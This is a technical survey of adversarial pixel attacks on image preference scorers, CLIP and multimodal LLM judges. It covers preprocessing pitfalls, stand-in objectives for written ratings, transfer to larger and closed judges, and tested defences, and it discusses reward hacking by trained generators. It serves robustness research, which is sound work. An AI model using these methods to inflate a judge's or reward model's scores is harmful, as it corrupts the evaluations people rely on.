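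Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar gap in 2017. Their attack succeeded on 98.2% of news stories against an ordinary classifier. Training on embedding noise reduced this to 87.4%, and training on real character swaps reduced it to 69.3%. Both studies suggest that training should focus more on directions that lead to real text than on arbitrary directions around an embedding. However, Tamber and colleagues used only one gradient step in their PGD training, and more steps might have given better protection.

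The language-model swaps succeeded at least 96% of the time against every version, but over hundreds of steps they can change what a response means. In one of the paper's examples, the swaps turned the end of a harmful guide into garbled text that partly warned against the project, so some of the increase in its score may have been justified.

The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots. In this setting the chatbot itself acts as the attacker, because training rewards it for any response that scores well. An AI judge preferred responses from the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and responses from the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with ties making up the rest. (These figures are for medium training strength and the stronger of two penalties on drifting from the original chatbot.)

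### Text robustness does not cover the image

Tang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, on perturbed images, perturbed text or both. They tested each version on clean inputs and on inputs with the image, the text or both altered. Training on perturbed text gave most of the robustness to reworded instructions, and training on both was only marginally better than training on text alone when the test involved rewording. Robustness to altered images required training on altered images.

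The text-side benefit is less certain than it appears from this comparison. In a separate test on exam questions, the accuracy of a model with standard training fell by 2.3 points when the instructions changed. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points with the full method and stayed level with a version that left out the embedding attack. Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the embedding attack may have added nothing to their other changes, which included training on five instruction templates.

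The model in this study answers questions and doesn't score images, but a dual encoder's structure gives a stronger reason to expect the same result for a scorer such as PickScore. If a developer retrains only the text network, every image still produces the same vector, which responds to pixel changes exactly as before. Retraining can change the text vector that the attacker targets, but the attacker can compute the new one with a single forward pass and run PGD against it.

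## What goes wrong between the pixels and the score?

The examples so far assume that the scorer receives exactly the pixels the attacker computed. In practice, it receives an image file, which ordinary software processes before the neural network does. PGD needs a gradient that passes back through this software, and the finished perturbation has to survive the same processing. If either condition fails, the score hardly changes, and a tester may mistake a broken attack for a robust scorer.

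For PickScore, which uses CLIP's standard preprocessing, the steps are:

1. Decode the file into whole numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel.
2. Resize the image so that its shorter side is 224 pixels.
3. Crop the central 224 by 224 square.
4. Divide every value by 255.
5. Normalise each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation.
6. Cut the square into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turn each into a vector.
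7. Run the image network on the patches and compare its output with the text vector.

Everything after decoding has a usable gradient in principle. Most of the trouble comes from the way the software carries out the steps.

### Code that cuts the gradient path

The example code for PickScore and HPSv2 runs the model with gradients switched off, which saves memory when only a score is needed. An attacker who copies this code gets no gradient. This failure is at least easy to notice, because PyTorch, the library that runs these models, stops with an error.

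Switching gradients back on may not be enough, because the preprocessing can happen outside PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes two versions of its image processors. One uses the Python imaging library PIL and NumPy arrays, which don't record the operations needed for backpropagation. The other uses PyTorch tensors, so gradients can pass through it if every operation in that model's processor supports them. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the tensor version is now the default, but older attack code may still use the PIL version.

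In *Gradient through image processor*, a post on the PyTorch forum, a user got a gradient for the processed image but not for the original. The user also saw an error message, but PyTorch gives that message for any tensor that is itself the result of a calculation, unless it is asked to keep the gradient. The message therefore doesn't prove that the processor caused the problem.

Many people attack the processed image directly to get a gradient. The perturbation then applies to a small, normalised copy of the picture, and the attacker still has to transfer it to the original image file.

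A cleaner solution is to rewrite the preprocessing with differentiable operations. The inference code that MizzenAI (2025) released with HPSv3's weights has an option for this. Its test script compares the differentiable and non-differentiable preprocessing and accepts an average difference of up to 0.01 in normalised values, or about 0.7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The script also checks that a gradient reaches the model's weights, but an attacker needs a gradient that reaches the image, and the script could pass even if none did.

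Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient however the code is written. The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation in the forward pass and substitutes a simple one in the backward pass. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests treating the output as equal to the input in the backward pass when the two are nearly the same, as with rounding or light denoising. Resizing changes the number of pixels, so it needs its own differentiable version.

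### Resizing and cropping

Shrinking a square image from 1,024 to 224 pixels on a side combines about 21 original pixels into each new one. If the attacker randomly raises or lowers each original pixel by 8 levels, most of the changes cancel, and each new pixel typically changes by less than 2 levels. A perturbation computed without accounting for the resizing can weaken in the same way.

When the gradient passes through the resizing step, neighbouring pixels that are merged into the same pixel of the small copy mostly get gradients of the same sign, so their changes add up. Each original pixel has about a twenty-first of the influence of a pixel in the small copy, but there are 21 times as many, so the predicted gain for a given ε is roughly the same. An attacker who has only a perturbation for the small copy should enlarge the perturbation and add it to the original, because enlarging the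 altered copy would also blur the picture.

The attacker's resizing has to match the scorer's. Libraries implement bicubic resizing differently, and some skip the smoothing that PIL applies when it shrinks an image. Without smoothing, some original pixels have no effect on the resized image, so the attack doesn't change them even though the real scorer would use them.

When the scorer crops an image to its central square, a picture of 1,024 by 576 pixels loses 44% of its area. The gradient is exactly zero at the removed pixels, so signed steps leave them unchanged. PGD's random start still adds noise to them, which makes the perturbation more visible without affecting the score.

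OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, lists two alternatives to this crop in its guide to image preprocessing. One squashes the picture into a square, and the other scales it until the longer side fits, then pads the rest with a plain colour. Padding also causes problems for attacks on the processed copy, since part of the perturbation may end up in a border that doesn't exist in the file.

### A budget in the wrong units

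Normalisation changes the size of a perturbation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on it, because the mean cancels when the original is subtracted from the altered image. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it almost four times as large. With CLIP's constants, the conversion looks like this:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 8/255 in normalised units | Valid range in normalised units | Real change if the code uses 8/255 directly |
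|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.481 | 0.269 | 0.117 | −1.79 to 1.93 | 2.1 levels |
| Green | 0.458 | 0.261 | 0.120 | −1.75 to 2.07 | 2.1 levels |
| Blue | 0.408 | 0.276 | 0.114 | −1.48 to 2.15 | 2.2 levels |

A tester who sets ε to 8/255 on normalised values gets only about 27% of the intended budget. The code runs without errors, and the score still rises a little. In the earlier example of the moon and the cow, the attack raised the wrong image's score from 21 to 24, above the correct image's 22. By the linear approximation, the smaller budget would raise it only to 21.8, which wouldn't reverse the ranking. The tester might then conclude that the scorer had resisted an attack at 8/255.

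Clipping goes wrong for the same reason. In normalised units, 0 is the average colour and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Code that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 raises every red value below 123 to 123 and lowers every one above 191 to 191, which leaves the picture grey and hazy. The simplest way to avoid both errors is to keep the image and the perturbation between 0 and 1, and make normalisation the first layer of the model under attack.

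Another units error occurs when the attacker scales the image to between 0 and 1 and then passes it to a processor that divides by 255 again, so the scorer receives an almost black picture. The attacker can catch this by scoring an unaltered image with both the attack code and the official code and comparing the results.

### Patches that depend on the image's size

Newer scorers and judges often accept images of many sizes. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, which prepares images for the vision-language model Qwen3.5, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four patches into one token. It enlarges images with fewer than 65,536 pixels and accepts up to about 16.8 million. A 256 by 256 image gives 64 tokens, and a 4,096 by 4,096 image gives 16,384.

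The number of patches is a whole number and has no gradient. This matters only if someone resizes or trims the image after the attack, because the number is constant while the image keeps its size. Qwen's processors round each side to a multiple of the merged patch size, which is 32 pixels here, so a side of 1,000 pixels becomes 992 and one of 1,010 becomes 1,024. A small change in size can therefore stretch the picture differently and move the patch boundaries, and a perturbation computed for the old grid may not work on the new one.

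HPSv3's code instead resizes each image to a fixed total of about 200,000 pixels. A 1,024 × 1,024 image shrinks to 448 × 448, but a wide image with the same number of pixels gets a different grid.

### Saving the result

Saving the adversarial image in an ordinary file rounds every value to a whole number. At ε = 8/255, this rounding weakens attacks only slightly, and it doesn't affect FGSM at all, because FGSM adds 8 to each whole-number value or subtracts 8 from it, which gives another whole number.

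Rounding does more damage when the budget is small. The attack that scrambled DBCNN's ranking used ε = 0.005, or 1.275 levels, and a change of that size rounds to 1, losing about a fifth. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image allows a third of a level per value, which rounding would erase. Some code drops the fraction instead of rounding. A value that should fall from 100 to 98.725 then becomes 98, and this change of two levels exceeds the budget.

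JPEG compression is harsher. It divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually with larger steps for the finer ones. Suppose it stores one pattern's strength in multiples of 20. If an attack raises the strength from 40 to 47, JPEG rounds it back to 40, but if the attack raises it to 51, JPEG rounds it up to 60. Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine detail, so compression can remove much of them.

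If JPEG compression is part of the target system, it also has to be part of the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) cites a defence whose original evaluation removed the compression from the copy that the attack used, so the attack was optimised against one model and tested on another. The attacker can use BPDA to include the compression. If the quality setting is unknown or random, the attacker can average the gradient over several settings (Expectation over Transformation).

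### Memory and low precision

Attacking a multimodal judge can also take a lot of memory. The 27 billion parameters of Arena's reward model take up 54 GB at two bytes each, or 108 GB at the usual four. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results from every layer. A pixel attack doesn't need gradients for the weights, so an attacker can save memory by not computing them. Gradient checkpointing saves more by keeping only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the others during the backward pass.

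Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*) ran PGD on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and on Llama 3.2 Vision. Even with checkpointing and two-byte numbers, they needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the budget. Testers facing such demands are tempted to stop before the score levels off.

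Two-byte number formats also round coarsely. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates PGD on the model PaliGemma 2 in one such format, bfloat16. Its logged values include 13.125, 13.250 and 13.688 because bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16. Between 16 and 32 the gap is 1/8, so a score could be 22 or 22.125 but nothing in between, and the attacker couldn't tell whether a step had added 0.03.

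Rounding can also erase changes to the pixels. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about one level of an 8-bit image. If the code stores the adversarial image in bfloat16, rounding erases any step smaller than half that gap, so the pixel never changes, however many steps the attack takes. Keeping the image in float32 and converting only a copy for the model lets the small steps accumulate.

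### Why a written rating has no gradient

A judge that writes its rating as text usually picks the most likely token at each position. A small change to the image shifts the token probabilities slightly but usually doesn't change which token is picked. The rating is therefore constant almost everywhere, with occasional jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The attacker has to increase a smooth substitute for the rating instead, which may not raise the rating itself.

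NVIDIA's example shows the method on a simpler task. The model gets a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?". The attack increases the difference between the logit for "go" and the logit for "stop". A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. After four steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher, at 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight steps the logit for "go" was higher, at 13.3 to 9.1.

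Subtracting the competing token's logit matters because an attack can raise the logit of "Yes" while making "Yes" less likely. Suppose the logit of "Yes" rises from 12 to 14, but the logit of "No" rises from 13 to 16. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "Yes" falls from 27% to 12%. Even the difference between the two logits can be misleading, because a third token could overtake both. The log-probability of "Yes" takes every other token into account.

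For a judge that gives ratings from 1 to 10, a natural stand-in is the average rating weighted by probability. It can rise without changing the judge's answer:

| | 8 | 9 | 10 | Weighted average | Written rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 60% | 30% | 10% | 8.50 | 8 |
| After the attack | 45% | 35% | 20% | 8.75 | 8 |

A judge may also write an explanation before its rating. If the attacker computed the stand-in with a fixed explanation, but the altered image leads the judge to write a different one, the probabilities the attack optimised no longer apply.

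The stand-in may also measure something other than preference. The probability that the judge answers "Yes" to a question about a picture's content is a poor measure of how attractive it would rate the picture. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, the attack raised this probability, called VQAScore, from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100. The written rating under another protocol, VIEScore, rose only from 89.2 to 89.9. VIEScore started closer to the maximum, but it still covered only a small part of the remaining distance.

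Targeting the written rating directly doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues also tried making the model more likely to write "100.0". This lowered VQAScore by 1.6 points and raised VIEScore, the written rating, by only 0.6. The "Yes" objective without its second term raised VIEScore by only 0.4.

### Telling a robust scorer from a broken attack

The easiest comparison for an attack is random noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image and checking that they succeed less often than the attack. For a fair test, each pixel value should move up or down at random by the full ε, because noise drawn uniformly from the allowed range moves values by only half as much on average. If PGD does no better than the best of these random images, the gradient it follows is probably useless.

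The next check is to double the number of steps. If the score keeps rising, the original attack stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues propose a stricter rule, flagging any run whose last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. They also found that the PGD code in four popular libraries, including Torchattacks, returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded, so a tester should keep the image with the highest score.

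An attack with a very large budget must succeed, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can already turn any picture plain grey. The next table compares a defended classifier from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) with the two models that Fox and colleagues attacked.

| Budget | Defended classifier | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.8% | 79.0% | 33.0% |
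| 16/255 | 26.6% | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 64/255 | 8.1% | not tested | not tested |
| 128/255 | not tested | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| Largest tested | 0% | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The classifier's accuracy falls to zero, as it should. The vision-language models' accuracy does not, even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. Some answers are easy to guess without seeing the image, and the marking rule accepted partial matches, so accuracy might not reach zero even under a strong attack. But Llama's accuracy barely changes between 8/255 and 255/255, which suggests the attack was weak. The loss in the paper's formula depends on the image and the question but not on the correct answer. If the code follows the formula, the attack may have maximised the wrong quantity. Fox and colleagues' finding that Llama loses less accuracy than LLaVA is therefore weak evidence that Llama is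 more robust.

With ε = 1, the attacker can turn the image into any other picture, so the attacked image should score at least as high as the best ordinary image for the same prompt. If it doesn't, the code may be wrong or the gradient may be masked. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found a published defence whose accuracy PGD could not reduce to 0%, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and took this as a sign of masking. A preference score has no equivalent of 0% accuracy, so the tester can use the best ordinary image's score as the target instead.

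A finite-difference test checks the gradient. The tester moves every pixel value by a small amount h along the sign of the gradient, then by h the other way, and compares the two scores. The difference should be close to 2h‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. In the moon and cow example, ‖g‖₁ was 96, so h = 0.001 should give a difference of about 0.19. A measured difference nearly four times the prediction suggests that the code computed the gradient in normalised units. The test needs 32-bit floats, because a score near 22 in bfloat16 can only change by multiples of 0.125. It should also include a few random directions, to catch pixels that the gradient computation missed.

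Pintor and colleagues use a related test for unstable gradients, which computes the loss at 100 points very close to the image and flags the model if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. The 10% threshold doesn't work for preference scores because their zero point is arbitrary. A change of 0.1 is less than 1% of a PickScore of 22 but 38% of an ImageReward of 0.26. A tester should instead compare the change with the usual gap between the scores of images for the same prompt.

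An attack can pass these checks and still miss adversarial examples. The defended classifier passed five similar checks, including a search of 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed on. AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 39.4%, while PGD had reduced it only to 44.8%.

The last check is to save the adversarial image in the format the target will receive, reload it and score it with the official code. The tester should also measure the largest pixel change between the saved file and the original, since an error in units or rounding may have made the real perturbation smaller or larger than ε. If the judge outputs its rating as text, the tester should record the rating it gives this file, regardless of how the probability of "Yes" changed during the attack.

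## How far have these attacks moved real scores?

Researchers have reported large score gains on CLIP and on multimodal judges, but no published study appears to compare FGSM with PGD on PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 or ImageReward. Most of the evidence on these four scorers is indirect.

The closest direct measurement comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, who took a single gradient step to lower an image's HPSv2 score. They call the resulting drop the scorer's sharpness at that image:

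sharpness = s(p, x) − s(p, x − ρ · g / ‖g‖₂)

Here g is the gradient of the score and ρ is the step length. This is a one-step attack with an L2 budget.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2 score. During training, they measured the score's sharpness, meaning how much it moved when the pixels of the generated images changed slightly. When sharpness was higher, the images' PickScore and ImageReward tended to be lower, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Training seems to push the generator towards images where tiny pixel changes move HPSv2 the most. However, all the measurements come from one training run, so other changes during the run could explain part of these correlations.

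These correlations don't measure how many points an attacker could gain. When Kim and Sim used the same step in training, they set ρ to 0.01. If that is the length of the change over a whole 512 by 512 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical value changes by about 0.003 levels out of 255, too little for an ordinary image file to store. They mention that several steps are possible but found that one step correlated best with how well HPSv2 agreed with the other scorers. That supports using one step to predict reward hacking, but it isn't evidence about which attack raises a score more.

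*The Alignment Illusion* does attack ImageReward, but through its training data, as described earlier.

### One image for many prompts

In the best-known attack on CLIP's score, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for a single image that would outscore genuine pictures for many prompts at once (*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, 2023). Adding such an image to a searchable collection could make it the top result for all of those searches.

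For prompts c₁ to cₙ, the attack maximises the lowest of the n cosines:

min over k of s(cₖ, x)

At each step, the attack finds the prompt that the image currently matches worst and follows the gradient for that prompt alone. Maximising the average instead could favour a few prompts at the expense of the rest. With two prompts, an image with cosines of 0.50 and 0.10 has a higher average than one with 0.28 for both, but it would score lower than a genuine picture on the second prompt.

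Freiberger and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps, with a step size of 1 and ε = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. They started from an existing picture without adding noise, as in the basic iterative method. In one test, the prompts were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, while the altered picture scored 0.45 to 0.49 with all ten. An image of random noise never scored above 0.18.

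A larger test used 25 categories from ImageNet and compared three ways of making the image:

| Method | Access needed | Appearance | Genuine images outscored, 25 targeted classes | Genuine images outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from noise, no budget | Weights | Noise | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| PGD, ε = 15 | Weights | A picture with unnatural patterns | 99.76% | 88.6% |
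| Search without gradients | Scores only | Unrecognisable | 97.92% | 74.0% |

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the PGD image scored higher than all but three of 1,250 genuine photographs. The search without gradients did slightly worse after scoring about 1.4 million candidates. In another PGD test, an image that targeted all 1,000 classes at once still scored about as high as most genuine photographs, or higher.

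The attack worked poorly with ε at 10 or below, so we can't infer much from the 99.76% result about the usual budget of 8/255. But its task is harder than raising a preference score. A preference attacker usually has one prompt, and the change doesn't have to work for 24 others, so a smaller budget may well be enough.

The gains were also fragile. When the researchers blurred a square covering about 5% of the image made for the painting titles, the image's cosines fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever they placed the square. That drop would cancel much of the image's lead over the real paintings.

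Freiberger and colleagues repeated the PGD attack on BLIP, on SigLIP (a later relative of CLIP) and on a CLIP model with a convolutional image network. The altered images scored well above genuine ones on BLIP and SigLIP, but only matched them on the convolutional model. More than one model therefore has this weakness. Because the researchers computed new images for each model, the tests don't measure whether an attack transfers from one model to another.

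### The modality gap

CLIP is trained to place the vectors for a picture and its caption close together, but image vectors end up in one region and text vectors in another, a separation called the modality gap. Because of it, even a photograph and a fitting caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues argue that this leaves room for an unnatural image to match the text better than any photograph does.

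The gap can also explain how one image matches many prompts. Suppose every text vector has a component of 0.5 along one shared direction. An image vector pointing in that direction has a cosine of 0.5 with every text, so it scores higher than a real photograph with a cosine of 0.3. This may be part of the reason the altered images did so well on the 975 untargeted classes. The researchers' own explanation is that many ImageNet labels are related. When they targeted half of the terms for kinds of dog, the image scored only slightly lower on most of the other half.

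The altered picture's vector lies far from where a photograph's would. Its cosine with the original picture's vector was 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees, although people still recognise the picture. The gap between image and text vectors can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because ordinary classifiers, which don't use text vectors, have them too.

### Countermeasures against these images

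If the gap makes the attack easier, narrowing it should help defend against the attack. Freiberger and colleagues took the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector, then moved every vector towards the other group by a quarter of that difference. This halves the distance between the two averages. They chose a quarter to keep as much of CLIP's ordinary accuracy as possible.

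The table shows the share of genuine images that a PGD image outscored, with and without this shift.

| PGD image computed on | Score from ordinary CLIP | Score from shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.76% | 1.92% |
| Shifted CLIP | 52.88% | 44.64% |

The fall to 1.92% applies only when the attacker doesn't know about the shift. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation, and the image then beats 44.64% of genuine photographs. That is less than half the original figure, so the shift gives some protection, but far less than the first row suggests.

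The researchers also trained a separate network to detect altered images. They made 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, half of them altered with 100 PGD steps on a smaller CLIP model. The detector classified 99.01% of the test images correctly. However, the altered images in both sets came from the same attack, which wasn't designed to evade the detector. The even split also makes the detector look more reliable than it would be if altered images were rare. If only one image in 1,000 were altered and the detector made both kinds of error at the same rate, about ten of every eleven images it flagged would be unaltered.

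Freiberger and colleagues retrained CLIP to assign noise and fooling images to a special label, which lowered the scores of the existing fooling images. But when they computed a new fooling image against the retrained model, it scored about as high as the average genuine photograph.

### FoCLIP and its greyscale test

FoCLIP, from Chen and colleagues, builds on this work but maximises the average cosine instead of the lowest. The average cosine equals v · t̄, where v is the image vector and t̄ is the average of the text vectors, so the attack turns v towards t̄. A second term penalises variation among the cosines to stop a few prompts from dominating.

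A third term penalises pixel values outside a chosen range. Unlike an ε budget, it doesn't limit how far a pixel may move from its original value, so FoCLIP uses ordinary gradient descent rather than PGD.

Chen and colleagues started from a picture of sunflowers and optimised it for the ten painting titles, first for 1,000 steps and then for up to 50,000. They report an average gain of 42.7% on the paintings and 27.3% on ImageNet classes. The paintings figure may be relative to the PGD image in Freiberger and colleagues' test, since FoCLIP's average cosine of about 0.66 is about 42% higher than that image's. It can't be relative to the real paintings, which averaged 0.29 in that test, less than half of FoCLIP's average. Because FoCLIP had no ε budget, the gain doesn't show what a small perturbation can do.

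Perhaps the more useful finding is that converting the altered images to greyscale reduced their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. At those rates, an altered image with a cosine of 0.60 would drop to about 0.22, while an original at 0.30 would drop only to about 0.27. The researchers built a detector that flags an image if the drop is large both in absolute terms and relative to the starting score. It reached 91% on images from 25 ImageNet classes.

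They tuned the two thresholds on the same score distributions they used to evaluate the detector, so 91% is probably an overestimate. They also argue that evading the detector would be hard, because an attacker would have to give up the colour changes that raise the score most, but they didn't test this. Greyscale conversion is a weighted sum of the three colour channels, so its gradient is simple. An attacker could raise the scores of the colour image and its greyscale copy together, though the gain might be smaller.

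### What the CLIP results imply for preference scorers

PGD can probably raise PickScore and HPSv2 as well. Both use the CLIP architecture ViT-H/14, according to *ReNO*. Their scores are still cosines after training on preferences, and that training doesn't directly limit how much small pixel changes can alter the scores. PickScore's cosines are usually probably around 0.22, which also suggests that its image and text vectors remain far apart.

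The gain on PickScore could be larger or smaller. Freiberger and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, a smaller model that had not been trained on preference data, with almost twice the usual budget and many prompts. Preference training could have made PickScore more or less sensitive to pixel changes. The researchers also compared against photographs of the right category, whereas an image competing for a high PickScore has to beat other images made for the same prompt. Those images often have similar scores, which makes it easier for an attack to reverse their ranking.

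The BLIP result is more relevant to ImageReward, but the inference from it is weaker. Freiberger and colleagues attacked BLIP as a model that compares an image with a text, so they didn't test the scoring network that ImageReward adds on top.

None of the CLIP experiments used FGSM, so they don't show how much weaker a single-step attack would be than an iterative one. The difference could be large. In the comparison of quality models described earlier, the iterative version raised HyperIQA's scores as intended, but FGSM lowered them.

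### Multimodal judges

The evidence is better for judges because Wang and colleagues used the usual budget and included a noise baseline. They altered 750 images that DALL-E 3 had generated for known prompts, using 100 PGD steps per image at ε = 8/255 and the objective described earlier, which favours the answer "Yes" to questions about the prompt.

Two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, scored the results. Each has about 7 billion parameters. VQAScore uses one question about the whole prompt, DSG and TIFA break the prompt into smaller questions, and the other three methods prompt the model for a written rating. The scores in the table are averages out of 100.

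| Scoring method | LLaVA: original → attacked | LLaVA: change from noise | Qwen: original → attacked | Qwen: change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 → 98.6 | −0.5 | 75.4 → 89.0 | +0.2 |
| DSG | 87.4 → 98.1 | −0.3 | 82.4 → 96.6 | −0.1 |
| TIFA | 84.8 → 94.0 | −0.1 | 87.8 → 96.6 | 0.0 |
| VIEScore (written) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 → 93.2 | +0.6 |
| T2I-CompBench++ (written) | 84.3 → 88.3 | −0.2 | 83.4 → 94.6 | −0.2 |
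| Hwang et al. (written) | 84.8 → 88.3 | 0.0 | 81.0 → 94.0 | +0.8 |

The effect of noise is below one point in every case, so disturbing the image can't alone explain these gains. VQAScore and DSG increase the most, partly by design, since the attack used the kind of questions that these two methods use.

The attacks raised written ratings by only 0.7 to 4.0 points on LLaVA. On Qwen they raised them by 11 to 13 points, about as much as they raised VQAScore, so written ratings are not safer in general. Blurring the images lowered Qwen's written ratings by 7 to 12 points but changed LLaVA's by less than one point, and under VIEScore LLaVA rated the blurry images slightly higher. Ratings that hardly depend on the image, like LLaVA's, are hard to attack but also of little use for judging image quality.

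Simpler manipulations raised scores much less than the main attack. Printing the prompt over the picture in translucent letters raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points and Qwen's by 0.6. The strongest alternative attack, which made the model more likely to write out the prompt when shown the image, raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 16.8 points and Qwen's by 11.3. The main attack's gains on Qwen levelled off at perturbation budgets above 12/255.

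Wang and colleagues did not test FGSM either, and they don't separate the effect of the 100 steps from that of the objective. Their Qwen results are still the nearest available evidence for HPSv3, whose scoring layer is attached to the related model Qwen2-VL. That layer outputs a number directly, so an attacker could follow the gradient of the score instead of a stand-in for it. This might make HPSv3 easier to attack than a judge that writes its rating, but the judge results don't show how much easier.

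### Transfer to other judges and scorers

Wang and colleagues tested whether their attacks transferred to other models by scoring the altered images with larger models from the same families and with GPT-5, whose internals they could not access.

| Computed on | Scored by | Change in VQAScore | Change in written ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | +13.4 | +1.4 to +2.1 |
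| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | +11.4 | +3.6 to +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | GPT-5 | Not reported | +0.02 to +0.70 |

Attacks transfer strongly between models in the same family. On the larger Qwen model, VQAScore rose by 11.4 points, compared with 13.6 on the model the attack used. For written ratings, between about a quarter and a little over half of the gain carried over. A company that builds a private judge on a larger version of a public model therefore gets only limited protection from keeping the judge's weights secret.

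The paper describes the GPT-5 result as successful deception too, but all three gains are under one point and the comparison has no noise baseline. On the smaller Qwen model, noise alone raised one written rating by 0.8, so the GPT-5 gains are consistent with almost no transfer.

The available transfer tests for PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward alter images through a generator instead of changing pixels directly. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimised a generator's starting noise for one scorer and checked the others. Optimising for ImageReward raised ImageReward by 0.227 and PickScore by 0.048. Optimising for PickScore raised ImageReward by 0.160. The paper concludes that the method doesn't exploit the quirks of a single scorer. The 0.048 gain supports this only weakly, because under the Bradley–Terry formula it moves the predicted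 preference only from 50% to 51%.

Kim and Sim's results are more mixed. Before applying their own method, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several existing ones. On one set of prompts, Reward Feedback Learning raised the average HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 34.95 and PickScore from 20.55 to 21.96. AlignProp, another method that passes the scorer's gradient back to the generator, lowered PickScore to 20.21 even though it raised HPSv2.1 only to 24.93.

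Neither experiment predicts how well a pixel perturbation would transfer to other scorers. A generator can raise a score only by producing a different picture, and several scorers may respond to the same visible change. PGD, however, can use pixel patterns that no generator would produce and that affect only the attacked model's score.

A second scorer is not an independent check on image quality either. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16,000 edited portraits and found that PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores all track how attractive the face is. It attributes the pattern to preference training, since CLIP alone doesn't show it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used scorers also share a weakness in detecting structural artefacts, which persist in images from generators trained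 on those scorers. If an altered image scores higher on both PickScore and HPSv2, the cause may be a weakness they share.

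## Which defences have been tested, and do they hold?

No published study appears to run FGSM or PGD against a defended version of PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 or ImageReward. The evidence on defences comes from CLIP image encoders, from image-quality models that take no prompt, and from the training of image generators.

A defence can look strong only because the attacker didn't account for it. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 25 defences for image-quality models, therefore includes two kinds of test. In a non-adaptive test, the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended model and gives the perturbed image to the defended one. In an adaptive test, the attacker includes the defence in the gradient calculation. The defence described earlier, which shifts CLIP's image and text vectors, did far better in non-adaptive tests than in adaptive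 ones.

### Adversarial training of the image encoder

Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the altered images.

For a preference scorer, the inner attack could lower the score of the image people chose and raise the score of the other. Suppose the chosen image, A, leads the other, B, by one point, which gives a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31. If the attack can lower A by three points and raise B by three, B leads by five and the loss is 5.01. Training on the altered pair would adjust the weights to reduce that effect.

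This assumes that people would still choose A. Gushchin and colleagues point out that adversarial images often look worse than the originals, so the old ratings are inaccurate, and collecting new ones for every batch is impractical. They instead lowered each altered image's target score according to how much it differed from the original, as measured by SSIM or LPIPS.

Most researchers have applied adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, where preference labels don't come into it. TeCoA, from 2023, was the first method to make CLIP more robust on categories outside its training labels, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). It matches altered images with short captions built from category names. FARE, from 2024, needs no labels at all. As Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, describe it, PGD first looks for the altered image that maximises

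‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

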